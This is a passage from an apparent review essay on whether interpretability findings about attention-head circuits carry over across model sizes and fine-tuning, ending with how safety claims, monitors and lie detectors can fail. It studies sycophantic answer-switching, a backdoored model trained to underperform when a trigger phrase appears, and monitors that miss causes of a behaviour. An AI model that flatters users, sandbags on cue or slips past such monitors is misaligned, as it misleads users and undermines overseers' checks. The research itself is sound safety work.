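| Number of parts in the circuit | Parts | Sometimes steady, sometimes not | Increased, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task |

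Larger circuits often had more heads doing the same job, not necessarily more specialised heads. We may therefore learn from a small model's circuit which kinds of heads to look for in a larger model, but not how many there are or where they are.

The shares are good evidence that the same kinds of heads feed one another in the same order. They are weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stays the same, because with a share of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads that nobody has classified. The standard for classifying a head as detecting repetition was also loose, since a contributing head could count if its score for induction or for attending to duplicates was above average. Tigges and colleagues didn't swap the algorithm's variables between prompts, which would have been a stricter test. But Sun and Toneva's comparison of internal activity, which grouped Pythia models of different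 sizes together on this task, also supports the claim that the algorithm stays the same.

Some of the steps also differed. The larger models' circuits had duplicate-token heads, but the 160-million-parameter model's circuit did not. Copy-suppression heads helped all the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score, but in GPT-2 small they lowered the right name's score. So we can't always predict from a head's type whether it will help or hurt in another family of models.

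### When a mechanism appears, and where

Induction heads are perhaps the best candidates for a mechanism that most language models share. When a word occurs again, an induction head finds the word that followed it last time and raises that word's score. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head, which has already recorded at "Lovelace" that the word before it was "Ada".

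Induction heads correspond across models in four of the five ways that Trott distinguishes, all except the geometry of the weights. They have the same function in models of many sizes, appear at a similar stage of training, have the same relation to previous-token heads and tend to have similar relative positions. Trott suggests that induction heads are widespread because language models learn to predict the next word, and looking for earlier repetitions is an obvious way to do that.

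He tested the stage of training and the position himself, using heads that attend to the previous token. He compared nine Pythia models at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The nine models of each size had the same architecture and training data but different random starts. At 16 stages of training, he gave them sentences from ten English stories and scored each head by its average attention to the previous token:

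R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + ... + A(n,n−1)] / (n−1),

where A(i,j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when processing token i. A head that always looked one token back would score 1.

In all 36 models, the highest score rose sharply after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all of them explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores. The position of the strongest head was much less regular. Even among the smallest models, it was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but its exact position varied.

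This regularity is of limited use for predicting a finished model's mechanism, because knowing when a head formed doesn't tell us where it is. The models also learned from the same data, so their timing might be less similar if they had learned from different text. Trott measured where heads attended, not whether the model used what they retrieved. A head can attend to the previous token without affecting the answer, so he acknowledges that his results concern a prerequisite for a shared mechanism.

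### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Some abilities can't be studied in small models because small models don't have them. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave multiple-choice questions with four options to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

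The smaller model did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. So it may have learned some answers without being able to connect them to letters. It also failed a test that required no knowledge, only choosing the option that contained a given word. Studying this model would not have shown how the larger one chooses letters.

The usual methods worked on the larger model, Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. Of these, 32 heads and 13 blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Copying the activity of all 45 from one question into another usually made the model give the first question's answer.

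The most informative heads, called "correct letter" heads, attended from the end of the prompt to the letter beside the right answer and copied it to the output. Earlier heads supplied information from the text of that answer.

Lieberum and colleagues then asked how these heads find the letter. They compressed the heads' queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three without reducing performance. In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The query pointed towards the cluster for the right answer.

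They guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list. On this account, the heads receive the right item's number, find the label with that number and copy whatever the label is. The account should then hold for other labels too. They tested it by changing the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | What happened |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introduction | The three dimensions still worked about as well |
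| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | They recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The heads probably represent both an item's place and something specific to the letters A to D. "These heads copy the right letter" is a safer claim than "these heads copy the label of the right item", because the second claim also covers other labels. In this case, the more abstract description failed on new inputs.

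The Chinchilla study supports the claim that researchers can apply circuit analysis to a large model more than the claim that findings from small models hold there. It didn't take a circuit found in a smaller model and test it in Chinchilla. It also focused on the last stages of the computation, and it used six topics that Chinchilla knew well.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Shao and colleagues tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They scored the importance of every head and MLP block in the smaller model, then learned a table of weights that converted these into scores for the larger model. To train the table, they repeatedly ran the larger model with a mixture of normal activity and activity from an altered prompt, giving more of the normal activity to parts with high predicted scores. They adjusted the table until this restored the model's usual answers.

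They then measured how much of the larger model's performance the predicted circuits restored, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A random, untrained table scored about 0.25. The results below are for a task with simple multiple-choice questions.

| Smaller and larger model | Circuit predicted from smaller model | Circuit found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above the untrained score |
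|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The reported recovery is the predicted circuit's score divided by the score of the circuit found by direct search, so even an untrained table scores above zero. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the untrained score from both. After that correction, transfer within Qwen2.5 looks close to a failure. The 105% recovery from 1B to 3B in Llama 3 is also less impressive than it looks, because the direct search did unusually badly on the 3B model.

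Still, for Llama 3 1B and 3B, a table of weights trained on five tasks worked about as well on a sixth as one trained on that task. Scrambling the smaller model's scores made the predictions worse. Matching layers by their fraction of the total depth did no better than an untrained table on any of the six tasks. A position like "about halfway up" was therefore too vague to identify the important parts, and a better mapping required experiments on the larger model.

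Differences between model families can matter more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia models with Qwen2.5 models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Doing 80% of the possible damage to performance on an induction task required ablating 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only six in either Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen2.5-7B. For indirect object identification, one ablation was enough in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models needed two to five.

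Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share keys and values. But the sharing also makes the counts hard to compare, because ablating one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads at once, so each ablation removes a larger part of the model than it does in Pythia. The two families also differ in training data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

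Even within the Qwen2.5 family, the most important head for indirect object identification was in the last layer of the 0.5B model but in the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. The first layer of those two larger models was also critical for recalling facts, so it may do general processing that many tasks need rather than contain a circuit for either task.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models of about 1 billion parameters with different architectures. Induction and previous-token heads formed in the first 0.3% to 2% of training in all three, but the circuits for tasks that combined several operations differed between models. If such differences persist at 70 billion parameters and above, each leading model will need its own circuit analysis. Xu suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead of trying to carry a particular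 circuit over from one model to another.

### Do better models become more alike?

Findings might carry over more easily between large models if networks became more alike as they improved. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images.

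Much of the original evidence came from comparing which items vision models and language models represent as similar. For each of 1,024 captioned images, researchers listed the ten other images that a vision model represented most like it, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most like its caption. The score was the share of the ten listed images whose captions were also listed. More capable language models tended to have higher scores.

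However, some measures of similarity between models increase with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Longer activity vectors produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which caption belonged to which image. After they corrected for it, overall similarity largely stopped increasing with model size. The same items still tended to be neighbours in different models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match in the same way.

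*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. The study connected all the items in the shortest possible network of links and found that better models agreed more on which items were linked. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure largely repeats the earlier one. It also found that the correction for chance can mislead when researchers select the best-matching layers. When the study compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with language-model size. It therefore remains open whether whole representations converge.

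Agreement between models also depends on the size of the collection. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are more similar to the original item, so the comparison tests finer distinctions. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Vision and language models thus agree about broad categories but much less about which items within them are most alike. Agreement fell much less between models trained on the same kind of data, and this result is more relevant to whether findings carry over from one language model to another.

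Models with similar representations may still use them in different computations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a classifier could first predict from the model's activity whether its answer would be right. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

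Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates the measure used for these scores. In a separate comparison, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The 0.875 is therefore poor evidence that training made the models alike. The later drop is harder to explain by width, because it occurred in the same models.

Usama and Chang also trained classifiers to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be right, then applied them to other models. There the classifiers were 66% accurate, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common result. Removing the information the classifiers used changed at most 5.5% of answers. The models may share some information about whether they are right, but it hardly affects their answers.

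The Platonic hypothesis is about what networks represent, not how they compute. Stronger evidence for it would give us more reason to look for the same features in two large models, but we would still have to test whether the models use those features in the same way.

### The gap to current models

The largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits has 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 145 times as many parameters and was trained on about 50 times as much text, so its training took roughly 7,000 times as much computation. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, though their developers rarely publish their sizes. Chinchilla is closer in size to these models, but it dates from 2022 and the detailed study of it covered only one ability.

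Training has also changed. The Pythia models learned only to predict text. Developers now also train their leading models to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. These models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, whereas most of the circuit studies above examined the choice of a single word or letter.

The evidence for a stable algorithm covers an 18-fold range of sizes within one family. Applying it to a current model means extrapolating to a much larger size and to a different architecture, data and training. This carries the same risk as generalising from jadeite to nephrite in Kim's example. The extrapolation is most reasonable for mechanisms such as induction heads, which help with the basic task of predicting text and have appeared in several families. It is less reasonable for tasks that a model could solve in many ways. Tigges and colleagues expect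 that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may show less agreement between sizes.

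## Does a mechanism survive fine-tuning?

Godman's argument about shared history implies that even detailed findings about a model should have a good chance of holding in its fine-tuned versions. Developers fine-tune almost every model that people use, often several times, so a finding that didn't hold after fine-tuning would soon be out of date.

### Seven boxes in Llama-7B

The best-known evidence that mechanisms survive fine-tuning comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies entity tracking in Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023, and in three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations between users and a chatbot, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic problems. FLoat's fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, while Goat's used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains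 a small correction to add to them.

Each prompt placed seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with a question such as "Box F contains the". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time. Using path patching, the researchers traced a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, counting a head again if it worked at a second place in the prompt. The heads form four groups:

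1. Five structure readers, at the first mention of the box's label, gather information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty position detectors, at the label in the question, use this to work out where in the list the right object is.
3. Seven position transmitters carry the position to the last word of the prompt.
4. Forty value fetchers use the position to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

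To check these functions, the researchers copied a group's activity from one prompt into another. For example, the main prompt might ask for the first object in its list, while a second prompt, with different boxes and objects, asks for the third. If the group carries a position, copying its activity from the second prompt into the main one should make the model name the third object in the main prompt's list. If the group carries the object itself, the model should name the object the second prompt asks for. In this test, all 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 detectors and five of the seven transmitters carried the position. The test didn't show what the structure readers carry, so the only evidence for their name is where they attend.

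The same heads had the same functions in the three fine-tuned models, and the value fetchers performed theirs better. The researchers also tested the 72 heads from Llama in each model by replacing every other head's output with its average and leaving the MLP blocks intact.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 100% |
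| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. A list of heads from one model therefore worked in three others without adjustment, which is a strong result for a claim about location.

### Where the improvement came from

The last column makes the old circuit look more complete than it is. Arithmetic training raised Goat's accuracy by 16 percentage points but raised the accuracy of the old 72 heads by only 7 points, so more than half of the improvement required other heads.

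When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads. They describe these as roughly containing Llama's circuit, but each includes only 54 of its 72 heads. The value fetchers changed most, with 27 of the original 40 remaining. The new circuits are larger than Llama's partly because the researchers kept 90 heads from the first search and 200 from each later one before removing those that contributed little.

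The additional heads fell into the same four groups and performed the same functions. Some could apparently do so before the arithmetic training. When the researchers ran only Goat's 175 heads in the original Llama, accuracy was 77%, compared with 66% for the whole model. They suspect that some of Llama's other heads make the right answer less likely.

They also copied activity from one model to another while both processed the same prompt. Giving Llama the output of Goat's value fetchers raised its accuracy to Goat's level, and the output of Goat's position transmitters also helped. This worked only because the two models still represented objects and positions in compatible ways, which we wouldn't expect of two networks trained separately.

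The algorithm and most of the heads survived fine-tuning, and training added more heads that did the same work. Later work with longer lists showed that the description of the algorithm was incomplete, because position is only one of three ways in which models retrieve an item.

### Nine ways to train one model

Prakash and colleagues compared models that different developers had trained for different purposes. Gupta and Gupta (2026) had more control in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, where they trained nine versions of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and looked for the relevant mechanism before the training began. They studied whether the model follows the prompt or its memory when a prompt contradicts a fact it has memorised.

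The nine versions came from three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

The starting model followed the prompt in 56% of the cases where it clearly chose either the prompt or the alternative. The figure was 62% after supervised training on conflicting prompts and 65% after DPO. Reinforcement learning barely changed it, though most of the rewards didn't directly target this behaviour. On prompts like those in its own training data, DPO raised the figure from 59% to 96%.

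For six of the nine versions, the researchers ablated each of the model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most. Every list shared seven or eight heads with the starting model's list. A list made the same way for recalling facts from memory shared none with the starting model's list, so the agreement wasn't due to a few heads that matter for everything.

Gupta and Gupta also took one layer's average activity when the starting model followed the prompt and subtracted the layer's average activity when the model followed its memory. The difference is a direction in that layer's activity. Directions computed the same way in four trained versions of the model were almost parallel to the original. Adding the original direction to the starting model's activity, without any training, produced 35% of DPO's improvement.

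Subtracting the direction made the trained versions follow the prompt less often. The rate fell to 43% in the DPO version and 27% in a supervised one, compared with about 70% and 67% when a random direction of the same size was subtracted instead. The starting model's rate on the same measure was about 46%, so the subtraction removed more than training had added. This shows that the trained versions still depend on the old direction, but not that the whole improvement came through it.

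### Heads that follow a hint

The starting model in that experiment had already learned to follow instructions. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) started with models that had only learned to predict text and followed a mechanism through the later stages of training.

The researchers studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Switching to B is a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The researchers used three other hints: a made-up earlier answer that the prompt attributes to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a copy of the question, earlier in the prompt, with a wrong answer.

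They replaced the output of individual heads at the end of the prompt, one head at a time, with the same head's output on the question without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many switches this reversed. They then patched the top eight heads together and tested them on switches, most of which had not been used for the ranking. This reversed 92% of switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44% and the top sixteen 58%, because the effect was spread over more heads.

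The four kinds of hint depended largely on the same heads. In the two models where the researchers tested this, heads chosen without using one kind of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that kind caused. The heads' numbers differed between model families, as we would expect.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant does not seem to create these switches. In plain text, the original Llama-3.1-8B switched 75% of the time, compared with 58% for Meta's assistant version. The result was reversed in chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. On questions that both versions answered correctly without a hint, the original never switched and the assistant version switched 48% of the time. But the original could rarely answer questions in chat format at all, so this comparison covers only 40 questions.

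Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the new models chose the hinted answer 86% to 94% of the time on a set of prompts that had misled Meta's assistant version, compared with 80% for a version trained on 939,000 examples. The new models could also answer fewer of the questions correctly, which may be one reason they were easier to mislead.

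The eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's assistant version reversed 54% to 73% of the new models' switches, while random heads reversed at most 3%. The heads therefore carried over between models that were fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained Llama.

The heads' weights don't seem to explain why assistant models follow hints in chat format. The researchers copied some of the original model's weights for six of these heads into an assistant version, and its rate of choosing the hinted answer barely changed, from 80% to between 81% and 82%. The copied heads still receive their input from the rest of the assistant model, so training may have changed that input more than what the heads do with it.

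### What reinforcement learning changed

The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of its Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models from the end of each training stage, so Gupta and colleagues could isolate the final stage, reinforcement learning. They measured how much a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer. This effect grew during the final stage in 12 of 13 tests, by 1 to 12 percentage points.

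To find out where in the network this change happened, they ran the versions from before and after the final stage on the same prompt. They then ran each version again with the other's attention patterns, meaning the weights that every head gives to earlier tokens, in six middle layers. The result is the fraction of the difference that the swap moves:

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own),

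where S is the effect of the hint. Suppose that a hint adds 20 points to the wrong answer before reinforcement learning and 28 points after it. If the earlier version with the later version's attention patterns has an effect of 25 points, M is 5/8, or 0.63. (These numbers are invented.)

The real values were 0.61 to 0.73 in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whichever version received the other's patterns. Swapping the patterns in any one of 20 random sets of six layers per model produced a shift of less than 0.3.

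The researchers drew those random sets after an earlier control failed in Tulu. Some of the earlier random sets included layer 17, which isn't one of the six middle layers but contains one of the most important heads for following hints. These sets moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the middle layers did, and layer 17 alone moved 0.64 to 0.68. We can therefore say that the change passes through the six middle layers, but not that it passes only through them. The tests also used fewer than 60 questions per model.

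Another experiment tested how much of the change in behaviour comes from those heads that attend mainly to the letter of the hinted option. Changing how strongly they attended to the hint closed none of the gap in behaviour between the two versions of Tulu, and about a third of the gap in OLMo. Reinforcement learning thus left the heads in place but altered earlier layers, so a monitor that tracked only those heads could miss much of the cause.

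### From multiple choice to open questions

Gupta and colleagues also tested their circuit on open trivia questions where the user states a mistaken belief. Patching the circuit's heads in Gemma-2-2b reversed 15.6% of the model's switches, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed only four of 56 switches, while the best random set reversed three.

Patching did better in a test where the model gives up a correct answer after the user challenges it. It reversed 75% of these retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the standard for success, set in advance, was 50%.

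The fine-grained claim that these eight heads cause most answer switches on multiple-choice questions with hints survived several kinds of fine-tuning. The broader claim that these heads cause sycophancy fails on open-ended questions, even within a single model. In this case, the more detailed claim carried over better, at least to models fine-tuned from the same original model.

The broad claim names the same heads and asserts the same thing about more behaviours, which makes it riskier. It differs from an algorithm claim, which would leave out the heads. An algorithm claim such as "the model finds the answer that the user favours and raises its score" might still be true of open questions if other heads carry out those steps there. Testing it would require swapping the variable "favoured answer" in both formats, rather than testing the eight heads again.

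### When the model has more to learn

In all these cases, the model could already do the task to some extent. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why earlier studies saw so little change. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of math problems that it was bad at. For addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, training all the weights raised accuracy from 18% to 79%.

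At regular points during training, they took the 5% of connections with the highest scores as the circuit and calculated

change rate = average over steps of (number of items that entered or left the circuit) / (number of items in the first circuit),

once for connections and once for the heads and MLP blocks that they join. Connections changed two to three times as much. The pattern was the same with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and in two larger models. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, changed most.

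Some of this difference comes from how changes are counted. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so it could exchange nine out of ten connections and still count as unchanged. Searches for connections are also noisy, as Makou and colleagues found when they repeated theirs on unchanged models. But Wang and colleagues saw fewer changes as training went on and accuracy levelled off. Search noise alone does not obviously explain that decline, so training probably did alter some of the connections.

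Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through supervised fine-tuning in small steps. They estimated how much each connection affects the answer and added up the changes:

distance = sum over connections of |effect after training − effect before training|.

Fine-tuning changed connections in the attention layers more than those in the MLP blocks. Mechanisms for tasks that a model already did well changed less than others, but the change could still be large. Before fine-tuning, the model chose the pronoun that matched a name with over 85% accuracy, yet training still replaced many of the parts that mattered for this task.

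However, the distance can't distinguish replacing a circuit's connections from strengthening them. If every connection's effect grew by half, the distance would be large even though the circuit had the same connections. The improvement that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama's value fetchers would also increase the distance.

Chen and colleagues then tested the common practice of locating the circuit for a task and training only its parts, to avoid damaging other abilities. They trained the 800 weight matrices within heads and MLP blocks that had mattered most for arithmetic before fine-tuning, and kept the rest fixed. This worked no better than training 800 matrices chosen at random. Choosing the matrices from the circuit that existed after a trial run of ordinary fine-tuning worked much better.

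Wang and colleagues had similar success with LoRA when they allowed larger corrections in the five layers whose connections changed most. Accuracy on the addition and subtraction problems was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. They too had to know the circuit after fine-tuning before they could choose the layers.

These results don't contradict the survival of old heads in Goat or in the hint-following models. The parts that do a task may keep doing it after fine-tuning, even if they aren't the parts that training most needs to change. An old circuit may therefore predict fairly well which parts a fine-tuned model will use, while being a poor guide to which weights to adjust.

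### Does reinforcement learning disturb less?

Supervised fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could do before, and reinforcement learning tends to do this less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning also preserves more of a model's circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for the important attention heads before and after training.

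The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. After supervised training, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 heads and included 68% of the original ones.

Circuits this large overlap a good deal by chance. A random selection of 265 of the 576 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random selection of 296 would include 51%.

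| Circuit after training | Original heads included | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% | 51% | 17 points |

Reinforcement learning keeps its advantage after this correction. The 52% overlap for supervised training is only slightly more than two unrelated circuits of these sizes would share, so it doesn't show that half the circuit survived. Either supervised training replaced nearly the whole circuit, or the search doesn't reliably find the same heads twice. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would help decide which.

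Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the supervised model, not to the original one. If the resulting model had more of the original heads than the supervised model did, either reinforcement learning restored some of them or the difference comes from the search. They favour the first explanation but acknowledge that one model and one type of part are a narrow basis for it. They also found that the model's output probabilities were further from the original's after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone, so a large change in outputs is not a reliable sign of a large change in circuits.

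A circuit can survive fine-tuning and still change. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after a final stage of training. On math problems that both models in a pair solved, they estimated the importance of every connection between whole attention layers and MLP blocks. After reinforcement learning, connections were generally stronger, and the model relied less on just a few of them. In one set of measurements, the average strength rose by 19% in DeepSeek-Math and 14% in Mistral.

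The only pair that used DPO showed no such pattern, and the same measurements fell by about 1%. With just one such pair, the difference might come from the model rather than from DPO. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the connections mattered overall, not what each one computes, so their results are compatible with an unchanged algorithm.

### How the amount and kind of training matter

The number of weights that training adjusts seems to matter less than one might expect. Goat and FLoat ended up with similar circuits, although only FLoat's training adjusted all the original weights. When Prakash and colleagues ran FLoat with only the 175 heads from Goat's circuit, it kept 96% of its accuracy. Very restricted training may still change a circuit less. Wang and colleagues found fewer circuit changes with IA3, which trains far fewer parameters than LoRA.

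The number of fine-tuning examples also doesn't reliably predict whether a mechanism will change, since 200 were enough to make Llama follow hints in chat format. But an update can be too small to matter. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, the relative change in the weights from reinforcement learning was 45 times smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter version, and the effect of hints stayed the same. Because the update was so small, this result is little evidence about whether reinforcement learning strengthens hint-following in larger models.

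What the model still has to learn may matter more. Training adjusts weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error. If some heads already do most of a task, training can improve the model's answers quickly by strengthening those heads or improving their input. If no heads do it well, training has to connect parts in new ways. This would explain why fine-tuning first changes how strongly, and in which formats, a model uses a mechanism. Connections would change next, and the list of important heads after that. This is a conjecture, because the studies that found stability and those that found change used different tasks, models and search methods. A direct test would apply one method to one model, on tasks ranging from those it almost always fails before fine-tuning to those it already does almost perfectly, and repeat each search to measure how much the results vary by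 chance.

The algorithm is hardest to place in this order. It stayed the same in the entity-tracking models, but the studies of newly learned tasks compared lists of parts and the strengths of connections, and didn't test the algorithm's steps. For some of those tasks, the model may not have had much of an algorithm to preserve. Before fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' circuit for addition and subtraction reproduced the behaviour of a model that got most of the harder sums wrong. A circuit that faithfully reproduces wrong answers doesn't have to contain a working procedure for addition, so the claim that the model adds in the same way as before might not be true or false in any useful sense.

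## How finely should a safety claim be stated?

A developer may use a mechanistic claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The claim then has to hold in conversations nobody has tested, and often after further training. How much detail it needs depends on what the developer wants to do with it.

### Four uses of a claim

The least demanding use of a safety claim is to warn that a behaviour may occur. "Training a model to give bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers on other subjects" is a useful warning, even though it doesn't mention any part of the network. Warnings should be broad, since missing a dangerous case is usually worse than checking a harmless one.

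To monitor a model for a behaviour, developers need to know where in the model to look. They can use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity at one layer and gives a score. They have to choose the layer, fit the probe to one version of the model and set the score that triggers an alarm. The claim that "the model represents whether it is lying" doesn't help with any of these steps. However, the probe can use a signal that accompanies lying without causing it, as long as the two continue to occur together.

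To change a behaviour without side effects, a developer needs to find a cause of it that affects little else. Ablating whole MLP blocks, by contrast, tends to harm many tasks. A signal that is good for detecting a behaviour may also be a poor means of controlling it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that success at detecting deception did not always go with success at controlling it.

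As the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues showed, overwriting a layer's activity supports a claim about control only under the conditions tested. A classifier that predicts refusal from the same activity could be used to monitor for refusal, but it doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An experimenter might also show that a certain change would have made the model refuse one jailbreak, but that result doesn't extend to other prompts without an explanation of how the model's parts work together.

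The fourth use is to assert that a harmful mechanism is absent, and none of this evidence is enough for that.

### Why absence is hardest to establish

A coarse claim is safer to assert than a fine-grained one because it rules out less. For the same reason, it is riskier to deny. Let F be "these eight heads make the model follow hints" and let C be "something in the model makes it follow hints". F implies C, so

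P(F) ≤ P(C), and therefore P(not C) ≤ P(not F).

A safety case usually needs to show that the coarse claim, that the model follows hints, is false. Showing that the eight heads no longer follow hints is evidence only against the fine claim about those heads. Other heads may have taken over, as they did when a name-copying head in a small Pythia model stopped working.

Testing a model on randomly chosen inputs can't rule out rare exceptions to a description of its behaviour. Suppose the description is right on all n inputs tested. If the true rate of exceptions is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 successful tests, the rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day could produce about 300 exceptions daily.

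This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they may not. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes models called Soft-Trigger, which other researchers fine-tuned to do worse on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains a phrase from a certain family. The claim "it answers as well as it can" would hold on every ordinary prompt but miss this drop in performance, which is what a safety claim about these models needs to cover.

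Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A method may fail to find a direction for a trait because the model won't produce the examples the method needs, so a failed search is weak evidence that the trait is absent.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which covers warning and monitoring, is that detectors help alongside other auditing tools, even if they pick up something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they support, with at least 95% confidence, claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", which are close to claims of absence. From their tests, they conclude that the weak hope is plausible and the strong one is far out of reach.

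### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a layer's activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. To find it, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and calculate

v = (average activity when responses show the trait) − (average activity when they do not).

Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model writes tends to strengthen the trait, and subtracting it tends to weaken it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this lets developers monitor and control traits without retraining the model. The claim is fine-grained about location, since it specifies one direction in one layer, but coarse about the computation, since it doesn't describe any of the steps.

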